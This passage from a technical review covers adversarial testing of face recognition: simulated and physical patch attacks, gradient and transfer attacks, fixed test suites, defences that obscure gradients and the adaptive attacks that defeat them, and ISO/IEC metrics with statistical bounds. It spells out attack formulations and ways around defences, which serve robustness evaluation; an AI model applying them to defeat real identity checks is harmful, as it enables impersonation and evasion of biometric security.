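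They offered one piece of evidence that the gap can be bridged. They trained a normal network on about 491,000 photographs, and two weakened networks on the same collection without the faces turned far to one side. They then used all three to compare a frontal view of a simulated person with views turned by varying amounts, where −1 and 1 are the two full profiles. The table shows how much each weakened network's similarity scores differed from the normal network's, measured as the area between the two curves and averaged over 25 simulated people.

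| Network trained without | Yaw −1.0 to −0.5 | Yaw −0.5 to 0.5 | Yaw 0.5 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw below −0.5 | 8.69 | 2.83 | 4.68 |
| Yaw above 0.5 | 2.71 | 2.76 | 8.46 |

Each network did worst on the side missing from its training, so the simulator revealed a weakness that came from real data. But all the test images were simulated. The transfer condition requires a direct comparison of the losses on simulated and real images, which the experimenters could have made by showing the same networks real profile photographs. They also knew what to look for, and they had chosen a large weakness in the attribute that is easiest to match between simulation and reality. The check gives some reason to think that a known weakness will show up in simulation, but it doesn't establish that a weakness found in simulation is real, which testers who rely on a search need to know.

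### Patches on a simulated face

Attackers can wear patterned glasses, hats or respirator masks to try to fool face recognition. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) built a simulator for these objects in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*. They thought existing tests were hard to compare because each team used its own printer, room and small group of volunteers.

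Their framework has four modules. The first reconstructs a 3D face from a single photograph, using a generative model because morphable models lack photorealism. It adjusts the reconstruction until the rendered face resembles the photograph both in its pixels and in the features that a recognition model extracts. The second module places a patch on the face, the third renders the result from different angles and in different light, and the fourth passes the images to a recognition model. The standard test covers 200 faces from two public datasets under these conditions:

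| Condition | Range | Images per face |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | −15° to 15° | 30 |
| Yaw | −15° to 15° | 30 |
| Lighting | −60° to 60° | 20 |
| All three combined | Selected values of each | 108 |

That makes 37,600 images, which no group of volunteers could easily reproduce. The targets were ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet. In a survey two years later, Wang and colleagues still described research on physical attacks as focused on such classic models.

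Tests in the simulator revealed differences between attacks that did not appear in flat image tests. Yang and colleagues compared their attack, Face3DAdv, with an older method that prepares a patch to withstand random changes to a flat image. With full access to the CosFace model, both methods succeeded in 98% to 99% of impersonation attempts when the test only rotated or warped the picture. Under the combined 3D conditions, the older method's success rate fell to 60% and Face3DAdv's to about 72%. Concealment was much easier than impersonation. When the attackers computed glasses on CosFace and tested them on ArcFace under the combined conditions, 31% of impersonation attempts and 95% of concealment attempts succeeded.

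Five volunteers wore 3D-printed glasses and tried to pass as one person from LFW, as a test of whether the simulated results held in reality. The comparison below with another attack, GenAP, assumes that the physical glasses, like the simulated ones, were computed with full access to CosFace.

| Condition | GenAP, simulated | GenAP, physical | Face3DAdv, simulated | Face3DAdv, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
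| Pitch | 69% | 42% | 87% | 65% |
| Yaw | 95% | 54% | 98% | 69% |
| Lighting | 98% | 58% | 99% | 72% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the simulator approximates physical performance well. It correctly predicted that Face3DAdv would outperform the other attack under all three conditions and that changes in pitch would hurt both attacks most. However, success rates were 23 to 41 percentage points lower in the physical test. For yaw, the two attacks differed by about three points in the simulator but by 16 with the volunteers. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the physical test had only five attackers and one victim. Face3DAdv was also designed in the simulator that scored it, which should favour it there, so its larger lead on real faces is encouraging.

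The framework keeps the shape of the face fixed and changes only its surface colours. According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), the AT3D attack also alters the shape, using printed 3D pieces designed by searching over the coefficients of a morphable model. A simulator for such attacks has to reproduce both the geometry and the colours accurately.

### Rebuilt scenes and generated faces

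Work from 2025 and 2026 relies more on photographs, either to rebuild a real scene or to train a model that generates faces. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, point out that the scenes in most simulators do not correspond to any particular place. They photograph a real scene from many angles and convert it into a cloud of small coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, which lets software render it from new viewpoints. They then attach a fixed patch to an object in the rebuilt scene and record where it works:

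E = {θ ∈ Θ | S(θ) = 1}

Here θ describes the position, direction and lens settings of the camera, Θ is the range tested, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds. E is a region of failure like those that Ruiz and colleagues mapped, but its coordinates are viewing conditions, and an operator can change some of them by moving the camera.

Yuan and Zhang checked the method against matching physical photographs in seven scenes. Simulated and physical success rates showed 99.30% overall agreement, compared with 93.54% for the common shortcut of pasting a warped patch onto a flat image. In close views from the side, the shortcut could predict high success when the physical patch almost never worked. Overall agreement can hide errors that cancel each other out, but this is much stronger evidence than results from five volunteers wearing glasses. The findings do not apply directly to faces, because the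 study covered objects and traffic scenes and excluded surfaces that bend, as a face does when someone speaks.

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) describes a test environment in which a generative model turns photographs of celebrities into 3D heads. It is used to test a defence that looks at a person from several angles before deciding. The experimenters had to limit the permitted angles because the defence could otherwise have succeeded by moving until the patch was out of sight.

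Generated faces also let testers change one attribute at a time. Reaj (2025), in *GANDiff-FR*, made 10,000 faces in five demographic groups and varied the pose by up to 30°, the light over four directions and the expression over five levels. He attributes 42% of the remaining bias in the tested systems to lighting, but this figure depends on the generator changing the light without also changing the apparent identity. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) tests five forensic detectors for bias, using faces with controlled attributes from two generators. The study ran 250 statistical tests and corrected for the number of tests, since two or three would be expected to show a bias by chance alone at a 1% significance level.

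*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest check of generated test faces so far. It tested 24 recognition models on 12 generated datasets and seven real ones, and compared how the models ranked on each kind. The measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for reversed orders. Averaged over four error measures, the best generated sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, reached 0.87. SynMulti-PIE scored 0.03 and ControlFace10k −0.52, although their makers had designed both specifically for testing. In ControlFace10k, the models give images of different people similarity scores that are too high.

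A set called CemiFace was statistically closer to the real photographs than either of the two leaders, but its rank correlation was only 0.65. Some of the 24 models had trained on faces from IDiff-Face and HyperFace, two of the sets in the test, which may distort the rankings.

As with the patterned glasses, the ranking was more reliable than the scores. MorphFace and Vec2Face came within about three percentage points of the real accuracy figures on average. With the threshold set so strictly that no two different people matched, the share of same-person pairs rejected was off by 24 points, and the rank correlation fell to 0.79 and 0.77. Real datasets also disagree with one another at that setting, with average correlations from 0.58 to 0.78, partly because the threshold depends on the single most similar pair of strangers. Borsukiewicz and colleagues add that generated sets contain an unnatural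 number of such lookalikes. A search for impersonation failures would look for these pairs, so testers should confirm its results on real faces before reporting a failure rate.

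## Fixed, transferred and adaptive attacks

Testers can search simulator settings for faces that a system handles badly. Most computed attacks instead make a small change to an existing photograph to push its similarity score across the threshold. A suite may contain a fixed set of such changes, or the testers may compute new ones for each system. The same system can perform well against the fixed set and poorly against changes computed for it.

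### The attacker's problem

Suppose an attacker can change the photograph x that a face matcher receives. Let r be his own stored reference, v the victim's reference, s the similarity score and τ the threshold. His two possible aims give two optimisation problems:

- Concealment: choose δ to minimise s(x + Mδ, r), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The attack succeeds if the score falls below τ.
- Impersonation: choose δ to maximise s(x + Mδ, v), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The attack succeeds if the score reaches τ.

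*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) writes the same problems in terms of distance, which is one minus the similarity. M is again the mask of pixels the attacker may change, and ε limits the size of the change, often measured as the largest change to any single colour value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a limit of 8 keeps the change hard to see. For a sticker, M covers only a small part of the face, but ε is large enough to allow any colour.

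In a hypothetical system with a match threshold of 0.40, an attacker scores 0.75 against his own reference and 0.05 against the victim's. He must lower the first score by a little over 0.35 to avoid being recognized, or raise the second by 0.35 to impersonate the victim.

### Gradients, queries and transfer

An attacker with white-box access can calculate how each colour value affects the score and change them all at once. The best-known method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats this step:

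δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

L, the quantity the attacker wants to increase, is the score in an impersonation attack and minus the score in a concealment attack. The sign shows which way to move each value, α is the step size, and "clip" cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) gives the usual number of steps as 20 to 200.

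An attacker who doesn't have the gradient can submit many variants of an image and compare the system's outputs. The simplest method changes one colour value at a time. A 112 × 112 colour image has 37,632 values, so estimating the gradient once would take about that many queries. Evolutionary searches and other methods need fewer queries, but still far more than the three tries the bank app allows. The app also doesn't show customers any scores that could guide the search.

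A transfer attack is computed on a substitute model, so it needs no queries to the target before the real attempt. Tong and colleagues used two techniques to make these attacks more likely to succeed. Momentum steadies the search by carrying over part of the direction of earlier steps. An ensemble computes the change to the image on several networks at once, since an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool another.

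Success still varies greatly with the target. *AuraMask* (2026) tested whether networks could match altered photographs with the originals. After changes by LowKey, a tool for protecting one's pictures from face recognition, ArcFace and VGGFace still matched 97% of them, and FaceNet 47%. After changes by Moon, one of AuraMask's own filters, ArcFace matched under 1%, FaceNet 87% and VGGFace almost all. A tester who tried only one of these networks could therefore reach very different conclusions about either tool, depending on the network. *StyleAT* (2026) summarises transfer as the average ratio of black-box to white-box success across pairs of models, where 1 means no loss of success.

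### What the attacker gains from knowledge

Tong and colleagues studied whether an attacker benefits more from knowing a target system's training data or its architecture. Their attackers knew one, both or neither. Those without full knowledge built a substitute system, using other data or another architecture in place of what they didn't know, and transferred the attack from it to the target. Attackers who knew both could reproduce the target and attack it directly.

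The main experiment covered concealment against systems that assign each photograph to one of 100 known people. These are the success rates for computed stickers on the cheeks and forehead:

| Network | Knows neither | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 5% | 6% | 47% | 98% |
| FaceNet | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| ArcFace18 | 1% | 1% | 37% | 100% |
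| ArcFace50 | 0% | 1% | 14% | 94% |
| ArcFace101 | 4% | 4% | 8% | 95% |

The test used one photograph per person, and each percentage point represents one photograph. Knowing the architecture clearly helped attackers more than knowing the training data, though it added only four points on ArcFace101. Faint changes to the whole image transferred much better than stickers, succeeding in 40% to 87% of cases even when the attacker knew neither. On ArcFace50, these digital attacks did slightly worse when the attacker knew the architecture (81% against 87%), probably because attackers who knew it used a single substitute model, while those who didn't used an ensemble of four.

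Two details of the set-up probably exaggerate the contrast. The attacker trained the substitute on different photographs of the same 100 people, so not having the originals was only a small disadvantage. Tong and colleagues also built their classifiers on public pre-trained networks. If the substitute and the target started from the same network, the attacker had many of the target's original weights as well as its architecture. The results may therefore show only that a product is easier to attack if its developer adapted a public model that the attacker can download.

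DOA, a defence that trains a network on faces partly covered by computed rectangles, worked fairly well on VGGFace against glasses and stickers, with accuracy above 70%. But respirator masks with a computed colour grid still fooled four of the five retrained networks, including VGGFace, more than 70% of the time. A suite without masks would have made DOA look far more effective on VGGFace than it was. On FaceNet, DOA helped much more against masks than against glasses or stickers.

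### RobFace: a search done in advance

Running a new gradient search for every system takes time and usually requires white-box access. Zhang and Sun's RobFace does the searching once and stores the results. They built a set for each of eight kinds of change, including glasses, masks, lighting, pose and two sorts of faint pixel change, as follows:

1. They took 6,000 pairs of faces and used one network to alter one face in each pair step by step. Saving about 100 versions per pair gave roughly 600,000 candidates, ranging from harmless to very damaging.
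2. They measured the robustness of five networks, normally by running PGD against each.
3. A genetic algorithm, which improves a selection by repeated variation, chose between 1,251 and 3,360 candidates. It looked for a subset on which the five networks' scores followed the measurements from step 2, and favoured images that fooled many networks and separated strong ones from weak ones.

To test another system, one runs it on the selected images and counts how often its answer stays correct.

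Zhang and Sun checked the suite on nine networks: FaceNet, iResNet, EfficientNet, ReXNet, AttentionNet, GhostNet, RepVGG, TF-NAS and LightCNN. The correlation with PGD's results ranged from 0.90 for glasses to 0.99 for masks, age, pose and lighting, but these figures include the five networks that guided the selection. The average for the others was 0.95. (Zhang and Sun count three others, but nine minus five leaves four.) With so few networks, a high correlation can easily arise by chance. When Zhang and Sun dropped the two extra selection criteria, the glasses set had a correlation of 1.0 on the five networks that guided the selection and −0.83 on the others, which it ranked in nearly reverse order.

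RobFace is better suited to ranking systems than to estimating how often an attack would succeed, because its scores can correlate highly with PGD's without matching them. For lighting, the scores differed visibly despite the correlation of 0.99.

Testing FaceNet against one kind of change took 25 seconds on average with the suite, compared with almost three hours for PGD. Zhang and Sun report an overall speed-up of about 200 times, and their timings imply from 50 to 426 times, depending on the network. Building each set took nearly ten hours, plus the PGD runs on the five tuning networks. By a rough calculation that ignores differences in hardware, the time saved makes up for this after about eleven systems or versions, which a developer who releases frequent updates would soon reach.

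Developers may also train on a public suite. Zhang and Sun did so with one network, and its score for glasses rose from 0 to 0.98. They then selected a new set of images with a different random seed, and the score fell to 0.52. They interpret the remaining gain as a real improvement. But the new images came from the same pool, made from the same faces with the same network, so the retrained network may have learned features of the pool. A new PGD attack on it would have shown whether the improvement was real.

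### The 2025 contest at IJCB

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025) reports on a contest at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) that used only transferred attacks. The organisers computed them on a public ArcFace model that was not in the contest. One track was for detectors that separate altered images from clean ones, and the other was for matchers that keep working on altered images. Participants received clean and altered images from the public datasets CelebA and LFW, with ten types of attack.

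The private test used 11,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs of good-quality portraits like those in visa applications. The organisers made 44,000 concealment attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks from these pairs. Two of the four methods, PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM, compute faint changes from gradients. The other two damage the image, one by drawing a grid of black lines over it and the other by altering the most significant bits of the pixel values. Only three of the methods were new, because PI-FGSM was also in the training material, although the report describes the test attacks as unseen.

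Ten groups asked for the data, and the report covers the top five entries in the detection track. The organisers ranked detectors on APCER, BPCER and two combined measures of accuracy. BioLab's winning detector accepted 0.19% of attacks and rejected 3.47% of clean images. It was trained to recognise each of the ten training attacks separately, and it added up the scores for all ten. Team-Roma's detector rejected only 0.43% of clean images but accepted 8.73% of attacks, mainly because it performed poorly on the black grid. The last-placed detector classified every image as clean.

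For matchers, the organisers combined the attack success rate (ASR) with the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common:

robustness score = (1 − EER) × (1 − ASR)

Team-Roma won with a score of 0.51, ahead of Gradient Ascent's better entry at 0.42 and SaeidUCC at 0.24. The first row of the table below gives each matcher's equal error rate on clean images, and the other rows give attack success rates.

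| Test | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Concealment, black grid | 71.1% | 73.2% | 53.8% |
| Concealment, altered bits | 81.8% | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| Concealment, PI-FGSM | 40.6% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Concealment, SI-FGSM | 14.0% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.8% | 13.9% | 46.8% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.1% | 10.9% | 47.1% |

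SaeidUCC's matcher resisted the black grid best, but this means little because it made so many mistakes on clean pictures. Tremoço and colleagues conclude that concealment was easier than impersonation against every team. In a like-for-like comparison, this holds for Team-Roma and Gradient Ascent, but SaeidUCC's matcher was slightly more vulnerable to impersonation than to concealment.

Team-Roma blurred each picture, smoothing away fine pixel patterns, before passing it to FaceNet. The organisers had computed their attacks on ArcFace alone, so none took the blur into account. An attacker who knew about the blur could apply it before his substitute model and compute the change to the picture through both. The contest did not test how well Team-Roma's matcher would withstand such an attack.

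### Why a defence can look stronger than it is

Some defences stop a gradient search without making the system harder to fool. Suppose a matcher rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a change of about 8 levels can move almost any value to a different multiple, so images that fool the matcher may still exist within the attacker's limit.

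Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this problem and found ways around it. If a defence rounds the image, the attacker runs the real defence but calculates the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. If a defence alters each input at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If a defence processes the image so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes, the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly.

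Their paper also lists warning signs that testers can check for:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks.
- Random changes fool the system where a gradient search fails.
- A larger limit on the change does not raise the success rate.
- Even an unlimited change does not always succeed.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test, meaning an attack designed for that defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined 13 of these defences and got past every one with well-known techniques. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had designed attacks to maximise a quantity that did not correspond to success, so even a perfect search could have failed. The successful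 attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. For most of the defences, accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended model.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents based on large language models. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. Another, using a stronger model, broke 54% and 21% respectively. So some automation was already possible in March 2025, and newer models may well do better.

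### Voices, images and ballots

The defences in those two reviews mostly protected general image classifiers, but newer studies of recognition systems and media models report the same problem. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) tests a family of defences that clean a voice recording before the system compares it with the enrolled speaker. These defences had improved robustness under standard attacks. When the attacker also computed gradients through the cleaning step, one variant stayed fairly stable, but another, PnP-Gaussian, became much more vulnerable. The recordings that defeated PnP-Gaussian failed against the system without it, so a suite computed on the undefended system would probably not have included them.

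*Keep It Real* (2025) found a similar split among defences that compress an image and rebuild it. Hyperprior did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used gradients from an approximate copy. CRDR HR held up against all of these, and attacks that used its true gradients were usually the strongest, as one would expect when a defence does not obscure its gradients.

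Obfuscation can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-image classifiers that were often so confident that the computer rounded their outputs to exactly 0 or 1. The gradient became zero and the attack stalled, although nobody had added a defence. Changing the quantity the attack maximised solved the problem.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacks computed against it during training, has withstood adaptive testing better than most defences. But according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it scales poorly to large models, loses some accuracy on clean inputs and does not generalise to other kinds of attack. DOA's trouble with masks is consistent with that last limitation.

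### Attacks that fit the wrong input

A fixed test can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined the evaluations of 13 methods that alter people's own photographs so that face recognition can't match them. Most of these evaluations shrank the whole photograph to the network's input size or cropped it roughly. Deployed systems usually use five facial landmarks to rotate and scale the face to a standard position before cropping. When Parlayıcı and colleagues processed the same altered files this way, the success rate of a standard transfer attack fell from 54.8% to 24.3%, while that of their own earlier attack fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%.

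Most of the perturbation survives the crop, but the realistic process samples the pixels on a different grid, and a fine pattern that fits one grid is weaker on the other. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included the alignment step in computing the perturbation, the attack's success rate rose by 24 to 58 percentage points on a commercial system and three networks that were not used in the computation. A product that passes a test with the old files may therefore have benefited from the testers' preprocessing error.

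Ten of the 13 methods also used the same four thresholds, which date from 2021. These were meant to give a false match rate of 1%, but with whole images the actual rate was between 2.3% and 5.4%. Thresholds this low make impersonation look easier and concealment look harder, and these errors do not cancel out when a paper reports both.

### Choosing a test

Fixed suites are still useful because they take little effort to run, are repeatable, and don't depend on an expert finding the right attack for each product. A developer who changes a matcher every month can run RobFace overnight and see whether the new version does worse than the last, whereas an adaptive test might take a specialist weeks.

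The choice depends on what the tester wants to know:

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Has an update made the system weaker against known attacks? | Fixed suite, with the same preprocessing and a recalibrated threshold |
| How far can an attacker get using only public models? | Transfer attacks from several substitutes |
| What could he find within the permitted number of tries? | Query search with the same limit and the same feedback |
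| Does the defence still work once he knows about it? | Adaptive attack through the whole system |

Comparing different products requires more caution than comparing versions of the same product. Attack images computed on ArcFace are likely to be harder for networks that resemble ArcFace, so a product can rank higher just because its network is unlike ArcFace. Computing the images on several unrelated networks reduces this advantage.

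If a stored image fools the product under realistic conditions, the developer has found a real weakness and can start repairing it, but passing a fixed test shows only that the product resists those particular images. It would make sense to run the fixed suite on every release and pay for an adaptive test whenever the bank changes the matcher, the attack detector or the processing that comes before them.

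## What the suites measure, and how certain the figures are

Every suite, fixed or adaptive, produces counts of attempts and successes. Vendors usually publish the result as a percentage, often 0%. The value of that figure depends on what the tester counted, at which thresholds, and over how many attempts.

### Four error rates

The usual definitions come from ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), which covers testing and reporting. Laboratories that test defences against injection attacks have also used its measures.

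Two of the rates describe an attack detector by itself. For N attacks of one species, the attack presentation classification error rate is

APCER = 1 − (1/N) Σ Resᵢ

where Resᵢ is 1 if the detector classifies attack i as an attack and 0 if it accepts the attack as bona fide. The detector in the bank's app caught 222 of the 240 screen replays, so its APCER was 1 − 222/240, or 7.5%. For M bona fide presentations, the corresponding rate is

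BPCER = (1/M) Σ Resᵢ

Res has the same meaning here, but now every 1 is an error, because the detector has taken an ordinary user for an attacker.

The other two rates describe a complete verification system, with the matcher included. If the system accepts A of N impersonation attacks of one species, then

IAPAR = A/N

The bank's app let in 11 of 240, or 4.6%. The 2023 edition of the standard added a fourth rate, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate:

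RIAPAR(τ) = IAPAR(τ) + FRR(τ)

τ is the decision threshold. FRR, the false reject rate, is the share of transactions by rightful users that end in a refusal. Unlike the false non-match rate, it includes people whom the attack detector turned away.

IAPAR says nothing about concealment or database searches, so ISO/IEC defines separate rates for those:

| Complete system | Impersonation | Concealment |
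|---|---|---|
| Verification | IAPAR: the system accepts the attacker | CAPRR: the system rejects the attacker |
| Identification | IAPIR: the search returns the targeted person or, in some uses, anyone at all | CAPNIR: the search does not return the attacker's own record |

All four rates measure how often an attack succeeds. A high reject rate therefore means success for a concealer, which is easy to misread in a results table.

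Testers sometimes can't tell why a device rejected an attack. An iris camera may fail to capture a printed eye because it detected the print or because the image was too blurred. In that case, the ISO/IEC standard has the tester report how often the device captured a usable sample from an attack, instead of APCER. If the device doesn't react at all, the tester has to define a non-response (the standard's example is no image within five seconds) and report how often it happened. No response may even be preferable, since any reaction could help the attacker learn something about the detector.

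### Reporting both thresholds

Research papers on computed attacks usually report an attack success rate at a fixed false match rate. The tester finds the threshold τ at which, for example, 1 in 10,000 comparisons between different people match, then measures the share of attacks that succeed at that threshold.

Fixing the false match rate makes two matchers comparable, because a similarity of 0.40 may be a strict threshold for one network and a lax one for another. Otherwise, a developer could make any matcher look resistant to impersonation by raising its threshold. ISO/IEC gives the example of a system that accepts no attacks but refuses 65% of its rightful users. With a lower threshold, the same system refuses 1% of those users but accepts 41% of the attacks.

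A complete system has a second threshold, in the attack detector, and changing either one alters the result. The table continues the bank example with invented figures:

| Detector rejects at | Matcher accepts at | False match rate | IAPAR | FRR | RIAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.3% | 2% | 8.3% |
| 0.50 | 70 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | 3% | 7.6% |
| 0.40 | 70 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 7% | 9.5% |
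| 0.40 | 80 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.8% | 15% | 15.8% |

The second and third rows have the same false match rate, but the IAPAR in one is almost twice that in the other. A buyer who sees only "2.5% at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000" would not know that the vendor had tightened the detector to reach that figure, or that 7% of customers would have trouble logging in. The vendor might also ship the product with the detector set to 0.50.

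RIAPAR exposes this sort of tuning because a very strict setting raises the FRR. But it is a crude guide to choosing a threshold, because it gives one percentage point of accepted attacks the same weight as one percentage point of refused customers, although the two percentages are of different groups. If the bank receives 100,000 genuine logins and ten attacks a month, moving from the second row to the third would prevent about one break-in every five months and reject 4,000 more genuine logins every month. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a break-in costs, which RIAPAR leaves out.

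ISO/IEC is stricter about detectors tested alone. A report that averages APCER and BPCER into one figure does not conform to the standard. The 2025 UniAttackData contest ranked its teams by this average, which is a reasonable way to pick a winner but doesn't show which error a detector tends to make. The standard does allow the BPCER at a stated APCER as a single figure. BPCER20, for example, is the share of ordinary users the detector rejects when its threshold lets through 1 attack in 20.

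### One weak species in six

Averaging across attacks causes a bigger problem, because it can hide how well one attack works. A hypothetical suite has six attack species and 150 attempts of each, 900 in all. Five species never succeed, and the sixth, a resin mask, succeeds 45 times. The overall success rate is 5% (45/900), but the mask's is 30% (45/150).

An attacker who knows about the mask has no reason to use anything else, so the relevant figure for him is 30%. The 5% average also depends on how many species the tester included, which is an arbitrary choice. If the suite had contained twelve species, with the mask still the only one to succeed, the average for the same product would have been 2.5%.

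ISO/IEC illustrates this with two imaginary systems, each facing ten species of attack. System 1 detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. System 2 catches 85% of attacks from each species. Despite System 1's higher average, anyone who discovers the tenth species can get past it every time. System 1 would be the better choice only if something else, such as a guard, kept attackers from using that species.

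For this reason the standard defines APCER for one species at a time and summarises a detector by its worst result:

APCER_AP = max over all species in A of APCER

The set A contains the tested species whose attack potential, a score for the effort an attack requires, is at or below a chosen level. ISO/IEC concedes that attackers who know less than the laboratory, and who pick a method at random or because it is easy, would succeed at a lower rate than this maximum. An average could describe their success only if its weights matched how often real attackers use each method. Equal numbers of attempts per species are unlikely to produce those weights.

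When samples are small, the maximum rate across species can be high by chance. If a detector has a true miss rate of 5% for every species and is tested with 20 attempts from each of ten species, there is a 54% chance that at least one species will succeed three or more times, giving a worst-species rate of 15% or higher. A second laboratory that repeats the test will probably find a different worst species.

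Testing the apparent worst case again with fresh attempts solves this problem. ISO/IEC describes a similar procedure. Testers use a first round to find the attack instruments that get through, then test each of those extensively in a second round and calculate the success rate from that round. The strictest version counts an instrument as successful if it succeeds even once more, which avoids the estimation problem because testers no longer estimate a rate.

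### What zero successes can show

If no attack succeeds, the observed rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. Let p be the true chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If p were any higher, a result this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

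Two perfect scores published by the face recognition company FaceTec have very different bounds. In 2023, none of 2,100 presentation attacks got past its software, which gives a bound of 0.14%. In 2025, the software rejected all of 48 injection attacks, which gives a bound of 6%. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection* reports an APCER of zero for another vendor but omits the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a bound.

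With x successes in n attempts, the exact binomial bound is the p that solves

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing over k from 0 to x

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The bound is about 37% for the mask with 45 successes in 150 attempts, and about 2% for each of the five species with no successes in 150.

The upper bound on the success rate also depends on the confidence level. The FIDO Alliance's drafters chose 80% for their intervals in August 2017. For a test with 900 attempts and no successes, lowering the confidence level from 95% to 80% reduces the upper bound from 0.33% to 0.18%.

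The same draft set a minimum of 245 test subjects, presumably because 245 people form 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs. That is almost the 30,000 comparisons that the rule of three requires to support a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. But the pairs are not independent, because each person appears in 244 of them, and one person with a very ordinary face could cause several false matches. The FIDO rules therefore also use bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws random samples from the test results and recalculates the rate for each one. The spread of these rates indicates how uncertain the original figure is, provided that the sampling draws whole people rather than single comparisons.

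### The BixeLab test of Idemia

In 2026 BixeLab tested how well software from Idemia Public Security, a biometrics company, detects injection attacks. According to Biometric Update's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, version 3.38 of the software "went through 900 attempts" on Android and macOS devices. BixeLab used ten types of attack, including deepfakes, face swaps, replays, morphs and animated avatars. No attack succeeded, and the software made two errors in 300 legitimate transactions.

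Pooling all 900 attempts gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.33%. This assumes that the 900 were all attacks, which the wording leaves open. A month after BixeLab tested its product in April 2026, Aware (2026) announced "900 test scenarios", which turned out to be 600 attack attempts and 300 legitimate transactions. If the Idemia count works the same way, the bound is 0.5%. (Aware's announcement also mentions 300 attack transactions, perhaps with two attempts in each. Counting transactions would raise the bound to 1%.)

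The ten species can also be used to put an upper bound on the share of all species that could beat the software. If they are a random sample of all the species that exist, and any species able to beat the software would have done so at least once during the test, then n is 10 and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. If 26% of all species worked, a test of ten would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The test laboratory Ingenium also had no success with 15 species against FaceTec's software, which lowers the bound only to 18%.

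The figures 0.33% and 26% differ so much because they describe different attackers. The 0.33% figure is an upper bound on how often attempts succeed when the attacker uses the laboratory's ten species in the laboratory's proportions. The 26% figure is an upper bound on the chance that an attacker who picks a production method at random from everything available has picked one that works. A bank would look at the first figure if it worries about known deepfake tools, and at the second if it worries about next year's.

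An intermediate attacker knows the ten species and uses only the best of them. If BixeLab divided its attempts evenly, it made 90 with each species. If any species had a true success rate above 3.3%, the chance of every attempt failing would have been under 5%. The bound for this attacker is therefore 3.3%, ten times the pooled bound.

Pooling also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful. A tester who injects the same face swap through the same virtual camera 90 times has arguably run one experiment and repeated it 89 times. Statisticians express this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if attempts of the same species have nothing more in common than other attempts, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With m attempts per species, n attempts are worth about

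n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten randomly chosen species with 90 attempts each, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 0.33% |
| 0.01 | 476 | 0.63% |
| 0.1 | 91 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The two bounds are at the ends of this table. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to detect in a test with no successes, makes the pooled bound ten times too low. Once ρ is well above zero, more attempts with the same species help very little, but new species help a lot.

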